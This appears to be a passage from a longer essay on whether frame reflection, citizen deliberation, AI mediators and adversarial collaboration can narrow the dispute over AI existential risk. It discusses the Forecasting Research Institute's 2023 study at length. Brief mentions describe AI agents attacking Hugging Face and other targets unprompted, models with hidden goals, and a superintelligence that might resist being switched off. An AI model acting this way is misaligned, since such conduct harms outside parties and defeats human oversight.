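Schön and Rein believed that people could resolve a frame conflict through frame reflection, in which the parties examine their own and each other's frames while working on a shared practical problem. This seems to have helped in some disputes over social policy. There is much less evidence on AI, and nearly all of it comes from members of the public rather than committed advocates.

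### Working on the same draft

In Scholten and van Nispen's account, people who reflect on their frames state assumptions they normally take for granted, check whether those assumptions are consistent with each other and with new evidence, and try to see the situation as the other side does. Schön and Rein thought people were more likely to do this when they had to design a policy together and make it work than when they only debated.

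Suppose a government asks a risk advocate, an accelerationist and someone who holds the normal-technology view to write a rule for vetting new AI models. The rule has to specify which models it covers, when they are tested and what a company must do if its model fails, so the three can't just repeat the speeches they give in public debates. The risk advocate wants companies to test a model before using it in their own research, because that is where the crisis in "AI 2027" begins. The accelerationist asks how many days the testing will take. The person who holds the normal-technology view asks why the rule is about models at all, when most harm will depend on how a bank or a hospital uses them.

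All three have shown their frames by arguing over details. Schön and Rein thought people discover a frame when something resists it, such as a colleague who won't go along or a program with results nobody expected. The others can then ask about the assumption behind a demand, such as why a technology that the accelerationist thinks will decide which country leads the world needs no testing, or which test result would reassure the risk advocate. Someone who has no good answer has a reason to change the demand, and perhaps the view behind it.

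The three then redraft the rule, and they may come to describe the problem in a way none of them did at first, for instance as how to learn enough about a model while it is still easy to withdraw. According to Laetus in Praesens' *Challenges to Comprehension Implied by the Logo*, Schön thought that reflecting on a conflict could produce a new frame from the conflicting ones in this way.

Schön expected less from ordinary bargaining because he thought negotiated agreements tend not to last when the parties' frames conflict. If one side wants ninety days of testing and the other wants none, they could settle on forty-five. Both would still think the rule was wrong, and whichever side gained power next would want to scrap it.

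Outside experts have only a modest role in deliberation about frames. Braun notes that Schön and Rein considered the people who run policies just as capable of examining frames as policy analysts are. The analyst mostly follows the stories people tell about a policy and checks whether those stories converge over time. For example, some people may call a building project "urban renewal" while others call it "gentrification".

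### Early retirement, homelessness and computers

Schön and Rein illustrated the theory in *Frame Reflection* with three programs: early retirement in Germany, a statewide project for homeless people in Massachusetts, and Project Athena, a large experiment with computers at MIT. In each, people had to keep a program going whether or not they agreed on its purpose.

In the German case, companies often dismissed workers when they were 59, and the workers drew unemployment benefit for a year and then a pension from 60. The pension system, built to support people in old age, had become a way to manage unemployment. A 1984 law went further by letting people stop work at 58 and subsidizing employers who replaced them with someone unemployed. It lapsed after four years.

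The other two programs posed similar problems. People can see homelessness as a shortage of cheap housing, a failure of mental health care or a matter for the police, but shelter managers still have to decide how many beds to open each night. MIT started Project Athena in 1983, before anyone knew much about how students would use networked computers, so its staff had to work out what the machines were useful for while installing them.

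Schön and Rein chose these cases to show that practitioners can sometimes resolve stubborn controversies, so the cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. They also can't show that reflection on frames made the difference, because nobody ran the same program without it. And the people involved didn't think their opponents might get everyone killed.

Rein later became more cautious about how practical work affects frames. In *Primary and secondary reframing*, Rein (2000) distinguishes open debate, in which people reconsider how they see a problem, from a quieter process in which one policy area hands its problem to another, which then treats it according to its own goals and routines. Rein says that "conviction is replaced by practicality".

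At the start of the twentieth century, the French were unsure how to deal with unemployment. It took them a long time to arrive at a shared convention, which Rein counts as a real resolution of an intractable controversy. That convention partly broke down later. As unemployment grew, the government and private firms moved people onto disability and retirement schemes, and when the government eventually tried to stop this, the firms responded in turn.

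Working on a concrete policy can change a frame without anyone reflecting on it, and this could also happen with AI. If a government gives its cybersecurity agency the job of vetting models, the staff will probably test for hacking, because that is what they know how to do. After a few years, "AI risk" might mean hacking in practice, even though nobody had argued that hacking was the main danger.

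### What the Dutch committee left out

The Dutch inquiry into immigrant integration shows what can happen when investigators don't address the frames. Scholten and van Nispen analyze the inquiry using four levels of evaluation from the policy scholar Frank Fischer. The table adds a comparable question about AI for each level.

| Level | Question in the Dutch case | Comparable question about AI |
|---|---|---|
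| Technical verification | Did job programs for immigrants reduce unemployment? | Do safety tests catch dangerous faults? |
| Situational validation | Are immigrants' jobs and schooling approaching the national average? | Are AI incidents becoming rarer and less harmful? |
| System vindication | Does integration policy strengthen or weaken the welfare state? | Does licensing AI developers strengthen or weaken democratic control? |
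| Social choice | Should the Netherlands be a multicultural society? | Should anyone build machines more capable than people? |

The Blok Committee worked almost entirely on the first two levels, while the public was arguing about the last. Even on those two levels, it had a problem, because the government had changed its goals about once a decade. Officials first treated immigrants as temporary workers who should keep their culture so that they could go home. They later saw immigrants as permanent minorities in a multicultural country, then as individuals who should find work and take part in society, and finally as newcomers who should adopt Dutch values. Immigrants who kept their own culture were therefore meeting the early goals but falling short of the latest ones.

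The committee wrote its own definition of integration, which covered legal equality, work, language and respect for common norms, and measured progress against it. The Verwey-Jonker Institute, which reviewed the research for the committee, had warned that cultural integration had gone less well and asked whether past goals had been broad enough. The committee gave this little weight. It held many hearings but used them mostly to check the institute's findings, and didn't ask witnesses how their views of the problem had changed.

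Scholten and van Nispen think a broader question might have led to frame reflection. That is possible, but the committee had very little chance of achieving it. Before its final report came out, representatives of the two governing parties had decided to keep calling the policy a failure whatever the report concluded. A committee member from the Socialist Party, which had proposed the inquiry, had quit and publicly attacked the choice of institute. The case is good evidence that checking technical facts won't settle a dispute of this kind, but much weaker evidence that talking about frames would have settled this one.

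One useful side effect of the report was that most of the parties later wrote papers setting out what they thought integration meant. It would have been good to start with such papers.

### Does anyone have to be neutral?

Anyone who judges whether a frame fits the evidence has a frame too. The Dutch parliament tried to avoid this problem by using outside researchers, but critics soon accused the researchers of a multiculturalist bias. An AI lab, a safety institute or a university would probably face similar accusations if it offered to judge between risk advocates and accelerationists.

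People can find faults in a frame by its own standards, so frame reflection doesn't need a neutral judge. An accelerationist who says AI is only a tool can see that reports of agents attacking targets nobody gave them need explaining. A risk advocate who predicts that misbehavior will grow with capability can see the same need when a new model behaves better than the last.

Relativism is a bigger problem for AI than for housing. A poor district can have terrible plumbing and good neighbors, so a sensible policy can respect both descriptions. But a superintelligent system either would or would not resist its makers' attempts to switch it off. A committee that gives the tool and agent frames equal weight could make a fatal mistake if the system would resist, or delay cures needlessly if it would not.

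Schön and Rein can reply that people should take each frame seriously in order to understand it, but don't have to conclude that all frames are equally good. That answer works when evidence arrives in time to show which frame was wrong. When the evidence may come too late, frame reflection can still help the parties agree on what evidence to look for, but it can't replace that evidence. Agreement is also a poor measure of success, because a discussion could bring people closer by persuading them all of the same false view.

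### Who sets the table, and who will sit at it

Braun asks whether resolving a conflict is always good, since a settlement may leave unequal power in place and win over the people who might have challenged it. One of Braun's cases is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. For years, rich countries had treated population growth in poorer ones as a threat to stability. Women's health organizations managed to get reproductive rights into the conference's program. But radical critics within the movement had warned that joining a discussion of "overpopulation" at all meant accepting the idea that poor women's children caused poverty. Feminists still disagree about whether the conference was a victory.

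Critics who focus on AI's present harms face a similar choice. If they accept the leading labs' invitation to discuss how fast to develop superintelligence, they can ask for better terms, but they have already accepted that speed is the main question. Karpf objected to Amodei that the industry shouldn't be in charge, and that argument is hard to win at a meeting the industry hosts.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) points out that open meetings such as town halls and public hearings favor people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers, working parents and people who don't speak the language well. Research on framing also suggests that reflection competes with advocacy. *Approaches to policy framing* (Dodge and Metze, 2024) sorted 68 articles from four policy journals by approach. Thirty-three studied frames mainly as ways to win policy fights,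 while 14 studied how people make sense of an issue together so that they can act.

Change from below is still possible. In Cairo, relatively weak groups changed the terms of a debate that governments had controlled. Their moderates argued from inside the population agencies while their radicals kept up pressure from outside, a more combative process than the one Schön and Rein describe.

Trust can fail before the sides meet to deliberate. *Frame Changes and the Management of Intractable Conflicts* describes a dispute in Chattanooga, Tennessee, over proposals to reduce hazardous air emissions. Residents saw the planned facilities as hazardous waste incinerators and the officials as callous and manipulative, while the officials thought the residents were irrational. The two groups never met for dialogue. In Cleveland, city and corporate officials had misled residents for so long that residents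 often assumed new officials were deceiving them too.

The two sides of the AI debate do at least talk to each other, but they are similarly suspicious. Each accuses the other of running a paid campaign, and Alexander has called Pinker's public writing dishonorable. The 2006 article also says that frames in such conflicts are often quite stable, though its abstract adds that deliberate reframing has made some of these conflicts easier to handle. Trust may partly come from working together, so a lack of it at the start doesn't always prevent progress, but the sides still have to be willing to meet.

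### An evening at Harvard

The most direct evidence on AI comes from a public event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence threatens everyone's life. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

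Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies go ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. When Kestin and Soares treated each range as its midpoint, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people chose the same range both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

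The less people had read or heard about the subject before, the more likely they were to change their answer.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

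The last row represents only two people who changed their minds. If each were equally likely to go up or down, both would go down a quarter of the time, so the row isn't evidence that informed people become less worried. The overall pattern is better supported, and it makes sense because someone who has already heard an argument many times has little reason to change their mind on hearing it again.

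Newcomers and people who knew the subject well started with similar estimates, but by the end newcomers tended to give higher ones, so the event opened a small gap between the groups. Soares's aim was to persuade people, though this would be a strange result for an event meant to bring them closer together.

These numbers warrant caution, partly because Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. There was no comparison group, so the shift could partly reflect social pressure in a room where a speaker had just argued for one answer. The second survey came right after the event, and the effect may have faded within a week. Very few optimists seem to have been in the room. The audience had come to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent of them agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI researchers who answered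 a similar but slightly differently worded question in 2023 about the probability of extinction or disempowerment gave a median estimate of 5 percent.

The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 percent, and newcomers' confidence rose most. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity. But someone who has just discovered one of their own hidden assumptions should often feel less sure, at least for a while. The event seems to have persuaded people and raised some good questions, but it provides little evidence about frame reflection.

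### Asking the public properly

Deliberative polling is designed to avoid most of these problems. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing it in the 1980s, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the procedure. Organizers poll a random, representative sample of citizens on a set of policies. They give the participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups, and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Then they poll everyone again. Average opinions often shift substantially, and participants become measurably better informed about the subject.

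A deliberative poll on AI would be better evidence than the Harvard event, but its organizers would face an awkward choice about which positions to include in a balanced briefing. A briefing split evenly between Yudkowsky and Andreessen would leave out the normal-technology view, and one that included all three could still leave out Whittaker. Participants would then deliberate within the briefing's frame unless someone invited them to challenge it.

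Early public exercises on AI show the same difficulty. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans what they wanted AI labs to prioritize, and OpenAI agreed in advance to listen. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that a demographically representative group of 1,000 people took part over two weeks. They chose between pairs of possible priorities for making AI safe and could add their own. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* reports that the organizers told recruits the results would inform decisions at leading labs.

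This is a good way to learn what people care about. But comparing statements on a screen involves little discussion, and the question had already framed safety as the problem. An accelerationist would have asked how to get AI's benefits to the public sooner, and might have received a very different list.

Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to study an issue and make recommendations, allow for more argument. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* mentions the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI among a growing number of such efforts. It also says that institutions saw many of the earlier experiments as "nice to have" and easily kept them separate from important decisions. That seriously limits what assemblies can do for Schön and Rein's purposes. They expected people to reconsider their frames because they had to make a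 policy work, and members of an assembly whose advice nobody has to follow are not under that pressure.

### Machines as mediators

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through fair and reasoned discussion. Small groups in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion. The system drafted several statements meant to represent the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and showed the group the most promising. Members criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

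The participants mostly liked the process. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that they usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They often said they had learned about other people's opinions, although they never spoke to each other. The same review describes a 2023 study of Stanford's deliberative polling platform, where people rated discussions led by an AI moderator about as highly as those led by humans, including on whether the group had considered opposing arguments. It adds that research on how AI mediation affects engagement is still limited.

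By September 2026, some researchers were arguing for deliberation on a much larger scale. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that face-to-face deliberation can't include enough people, and that most social media makes matters worse by rewarding posts that provoke strong emotions. It points to tools such as Pol.is that limit how often people can comment, ask them to respond to others' views first, or show how opinions are distributed.

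These tools could clearly help large groups find out what they already agree on, but it is less clear that they can do much for a frame conflict. A system that looks for a statement everyone will endorse can leave out the part they disagree about. Yudkowsky and Andreessen, for example, could probably both sign a sentence saying that AI should benefit humanity. To help with a frame conflict, a mediator would instead have to describe the disagreement precisely enough that both sides accept the description.

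AI is also an unusually bad subject for an AI mediator. The companies that build the best models have a large stake in the outcome. Some risk advocates think such models may have hidden goals, and they would be unlikely to want one to draft the compromise on how to control it. An accelerationist could just as reasonably suspect that a lab had trained its model to sound cautious. Human moderators, or models that both sides had inspected, would at least avoid adding a dispute about the mediator.

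### What this leaves for committed advocates

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public. Few had written a book on the question, taken a job because of it or argued about it for years under their own names. According to Braun, Rein and a co-author, Laws, later came to see people's frames and identities as changing together. Reconsidering what AI is would require much more of Yudkowsky or Andreessen than revising an estimate. At Harvard, even people who had only read a lot about the subject changed their views much less than newcomers did.

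Public opinion matters a lot because voters can change policy even if the advocates don't change their views. But a public that has deliberated well would change the politics of the dispute without ending it.

The two sides also lack a task they have to finish together. Alexander and Narayanan can each publish an essay without the other's agreement. In moderated conversations like those Narayanan and Kapoor have held, no shared work fails if the speakers still disagree at the end. Authors from both camps have written a joint article, but nobody had to run a program based on it.

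Some less prominent people do have such a task. Safety researchers and product managers at the same lab have to decide whether to release a model, and legislative staff have to agree on the wording of a bill. Officials who vet models have to decide what counts as a failure, and they will find out within months whether their test missed something. Many of these people probably hold milder versions of the three frames, and they can't put off the decision until everyone agrees about superintelligence. If frame reflection works anywhere in the AI dispute, it is most likely to work among them. A researcher could test this by asking each participant, before and after the decision, to describe the problem and to state a colleague's view in terms the colleague would accept.

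## Can adversarial collaboration bring them closer?

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree plan a study together and agree in advance what evidence would change each person's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in the spring of 2023. By the end, the participants could explain each other's arguments well, but they disagreed almost as much as before.

### Fifteen extra IQ points

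The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did a lot to promote the method. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he traces it to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They were studying a visual effect together and had different theories about the role of attention in it. Kahneman suggested running experiments until they knew who was right. He would design a study, and Treisman would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when the results of her tests contradicted his theory.

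Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory. If they can't see how it would produce the result their opponent predicts, they concede that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can reason backward from it and much more easily find the small adjustment that saves the theory. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". They sincerely believe that their only mistake was to accept a bad test.

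A risk advocate or an optimist may answer honestly when asked what would change their mind, and still not change it when that event happens.

Kahneman expected few people to change their minds in an adversarial collaboration, but he much preferred it to "angry science", his term for the usual exchange of critiques and replies. In those exchanges, each author attacks the weakest argument in a caricature of the other's position, and almost nobody concedes anything.

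Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published a protocol for adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). The opponents choose a trusted colleague as arbiter and agree on a first experiment. Each says which results would change their mind, at least a little, and how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it later.

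They also accept in advance that the first experiment won't settle the disagreement. Each side may then propose another, because people often think of a better test after seeing a result they dislike. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Otherwise they all write up the results together, and each side adds its own discussion if they still disagree.

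Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented the method as new. In an *Erratum* (2001), they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already done something similar with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

### A dispute that survived three experiments

The protocol came out of an argument about an imaginary woman called Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and has demonstrated against nuclear power. Most people say Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky thought people make this mistake because they judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist.

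Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist in Berlin, suspected that the wording partly caused the mistake when researchers asked about numbers of people. "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party means inviting both groups. Hertwig had asked students about 1,000 women like Linda. On average, one group estimated that 132 were bank tellers, and another that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". A third group estimated that only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", so the clearer phrase seemed to remove the mistake.

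Kahneman and Hertwig agreed to test several phrases, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Both expected "who are" to remove the mistake, but only Hertwig expected "and are" to do so. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. The table shows their average answers.

| Description | First experiment | Hertwig's follow-up | Kahneman's follow-up |
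|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, students made the mistake with all three phrases. Kahneman was right about "and are", and both men were wrong about "who are". Hertwig then removed an extra category, high school teachers, that students had also judged, and they made the mistake only with "and". In response, Kahneman added five extra categories and asked students to rank them all first, and they again made the mistake with "and are". Each man's follow-up experiment mostly supported his own view.

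They stopped there, as agreed, and published different interpretations. They had still learned that the mistake depends on what else people are judging at the time, which neither side had predicted. Kahneman later said that all three of his experimental collaborations had ended messily. He came to see this as a good sign, because each side had pushed for experiments that might embarrass the other.

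### What the successes needed

Kahneman was happiest with his collaboration with Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. Both could see that such intuition is sometimes marvelous and sometimes wrong, so they asked when people should trust it. After six or seven years, they agreed on three conditions. Roughly, the expert needs a world regular enough to learn from, plenty of practice, and quick feedback.

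That settled the question they had set themselves but did not change their basic attitudes. Klein still admired experts, and Kahneman still enjoyed their mistakes. Both had also overcome objections from colleagues who didn't want them to work together.

A more recent project settled the facts but not how to interpret them. Psychologists had argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, the two are equally rigid, or extremists on both sides are the rigid ones. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together supporters of all three views. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity. The only one everybody accepted was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

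They then ran two studies in which a total of 6,181 people rated the accuracy of political statements before and after seeing evidence for them. In the second study, liberals moved an average of 14.7 points towards the evidence and conservatives 12.8, out of a possible 100. Extremists moved slightly less than moderates. The researchers all agreed that these differences were tiny and that sweeping claims about ideology and rigidity were probably unwarranted. But they had deliberately not decided beforehand how big a difference would have to be to matter, so the small gap between liberals and conservatives can be cited both as evidence that conservatives are more rigid and as evidence that the two sides are equal.

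Other adversarial collaborations have had similar results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 projects. About 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 percent that nobody's had, and 41 percent that it was complicated. One scholar said that "people don't seem to change their minds much." Nobody said that the results favored their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their mind enough.

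Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, and most thought the work was better than their other research. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one. The scholars advised others to choose an opponent who is willing to learn, find a neutral arbiter and write everything down. They also recommended involving junior colleagues, who have less invested in either theory.

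Isch and colleagues add that the method works best when there is a genuine, well-defined disagreement. This makes it hard to apply to AI, because nobody can run an experiment to find out whether superintelligence would kill everyone, whereas Kahneman and Hertwig could test their disagreement about the Linda problem by asking more students.

### Eight weeks in the spring of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get forecasters and AI experts to persuade each other in its 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. The institute then tried again with fewer people and much more support. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the result.

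They recruited 11 "skeptics" from the tournament, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the team expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The team began looking for them by getting recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. That is a sensible way to find people who can argue the case well, but it probably doesn't produce a typical group of risk advocates.

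The project ran from April 1 to May 31. The skeptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, along with other material on AI risk. Both groups then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. Most of the skeptics attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

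The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the collaboration, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics had extra reading and question sessions, mostly on the case for concern. If people doubt AI risk mainly because they have never encountered the best arguments for it, the skeptics should have become noticeably more worried.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before then. In such a collapse, the world's yearly economic output would stay below $1 trillion, or its population below 1 million, for at least a million years.

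| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Average at the start | Average at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end. Even the skeptics' small move is doubtful, because their median rose while their average fell. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another changed a number only to correct a typo.

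Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had started talking about regulation. One of the three went from 60 percent to 30. Another participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, which sounds more like a response to an argument. The study had no comparison group, so 11 similar people who spent those eight weeks reading the news might well have moved just as far.

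Estimates also varied a good deal within each group, which the medians don't show. The least worried person in the concerned group ended at 2.4 percent and the most worried skeptic at 2 percent, so the two hardly disagreed about the risk, even though the researchers had put them on opposite sides.

### Did they just misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed. The first was that they hadn't engaged with each other enough or hadn't understood each other's arguments. Scott Alexander had similarly suggested that many participants in the 2022 tournament had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them.

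The new study provides moderate evidence against this. At the end, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for AI risk rests on theory. The concerned participants gave the same arguments when they described the skeptics' position. The skeptics could also explain the other side's arguments that AI was improving quickly, that alignment is a hard technical problem, and that competition might make companies careless.

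This doesn't quite prove that the two groups understood each other, because the researchers compared the lists themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood their arguments. Some participants commented that it hadn't. But most people in both groups were satisfied with the other side, and a misunderstanding big enough to explain a 167-fold gap would probably have shown up in the summaries.

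A concerned participant had argued that *survival* would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The skeptics' summary of the other side includes nothing like this argument, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's overview of the study. The skeptics could list the dangers that worried their opponents, but they seem to have missed that some of those opponents thought disaster was the default outcome.

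### Agreement over a thousand years

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. This explained little, since one of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The researchers found much more support for the third hypothesis, that the groups disagreed about the more distant future.

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics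 said it would never happen.

The skeptics argued that people might still have to do the last few percent of tasks, and that robots would take longer to improve than software. They also thought society might choose not to use the technology widely, or find it too expensive. These are close to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow change.

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The researchers included extinction, the world's population falling by at least half, and people's average rating of their own lives dropping below 4 out of 10, counting each only if AI or its misuse caused it. The table shows the median probability that at least one of these happens in each period.

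| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' first three numbers add up to almost 40 because each is the median answer to a separate question. Over the whole thousand years, the two groups' answers were surprisingly close.

This suggests that much of their disagreement is about timing, which makes a big difference to policy. If the danger is mostly centuries away, later generations can deal with it, and they'll know much more about AI than we do. If most of it comes before 2100, people alive today have to act.

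But the agreement comes partly from combining very different disasters, so two people can both give a figure of about a third when one fears widespread misery and the other fears extinction. The skeptics gave a 4 percent chance that misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, higher than the concerned group's 2 percent. They gave a 0.02 percent chance that an AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by then, while the concerned group gave 12 percent. Estimates for the year 3000 also deserve little weight, because most of the evidence that people can forecast well comes from questions about the next two years.

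Many skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One told the researchers that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance that 60 percent of humanity dies is 1 percent or 25 percent.

### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

The last hypothesis was that the groups had different worldviews that also affected their thinking on subjects other than AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's overview, the skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity would be very unusual. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents as humans spread around the world. They thought a more intelligent newcomer is often fatal to the species already there.

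Because the two groups have different starting points, they find different claims extraordinary. The skeptics see it as extraordinary to claim that a technology will kill everyone within a lifetime, while the concerned group sees it as extraordinary to claim that people will stay safe alongside something much more capable than they are. Both groups can agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and still expect the other to provide it.

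This also affects the arithmetic. Someone who thinks extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 50 percent given the ones before, will put the risk at about 3 percent. Someone who thinks survival requires five things to go right, each with a probability of 80 percent given the ones before, will put the chance of survival at about 33 percent and the risk at 67. The second person is more optimistic about every step but ends up far more worried because they started with a different list.

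The groups also trusted different kinds of argument and different people. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future and wanted to see real systems doing dangerous things. If several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group would become much less worried, but most skeptics wouldn't change their estimates at all. One skeptic said of these researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me".

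Readers of the overview disagreed about whether this is a difference in worldview. One pointed out that we would need to know whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, they may be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another thought the group had no choice but to make a long argument, because anybody who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a bad guide. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the excuse for making them, and that this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting ability.

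That last objection is fairly strong, but it depends on superforecasters being good judges of AI in particular. Their doubts about the Mathematical Olympiad suggest they can assume too readily that change will be slow. The institute has proposed testing whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts, which would be more useful than asking either group to defend its preference.

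### A frame conflict or a bad place to start?

The study shows the third sign of a frame conflict most clearly, because the groups still disagreed after they could explain each other's arguments. It also shows the first sign, since the skeptics looked mainly for demonstrations of harm, while the concerned group gave much more weight to theory and progress in alignment research.

The second sign, reading shared facts differently, also appears, but it doesn't separate the two camps. The researchers asked how a year of world economic growth above 15 percent before 2070 would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten participants thought it would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Both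 groups included people with each view.

None of this rules out the simpler explanation that the groups started with very different beliefs. By Bayes' rule, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should move to 20 percent only after seeing evidence about 250 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Eight weeks of discussion seems very unlikely to provide that, even between people who share a frame. The one advantage of the frame account is that it explains why an argument that impressed one group counted for so little with the other.

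### Who was missing

The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version of the study in December 2025, but peer review doesn't make a sample of 22 people more representative. A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't recruit anyone for believing that delay is the main danger. The skeptics were mostly careful forecasters who expected powerful AI, thought it would take a long time to change the world, and often described themselves as worried about it. Their views are much closer to the normal-technology view than to Andreessen's. We can therefore learn little from the study about whether an accelerationist and a risk advocate could move closer in 80 hours.

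It also predates the AI systems that people now argue about. In 2023, the skeptics complained that their opponents relied on thought experiments. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Some of the 11 skeptics might now give higher estimates, while others might agree with Newport that the company was simply negligent.

The institute wonders whether another attempt would do better with fewer participants who work well together, meet in person and take more time. A narrower question might help more. Participants in the 2023 study had nothing like the Linda experiments, which produced results that somebody had to explain. Amodei and Newport's disagreement about the Hugging Face attack would suit the method well. An arbiter could record how each man expects the same agents to behave under containment that Newport considers adequate, have a team run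 the agents under that containment, and then let each man propose one more experiment.

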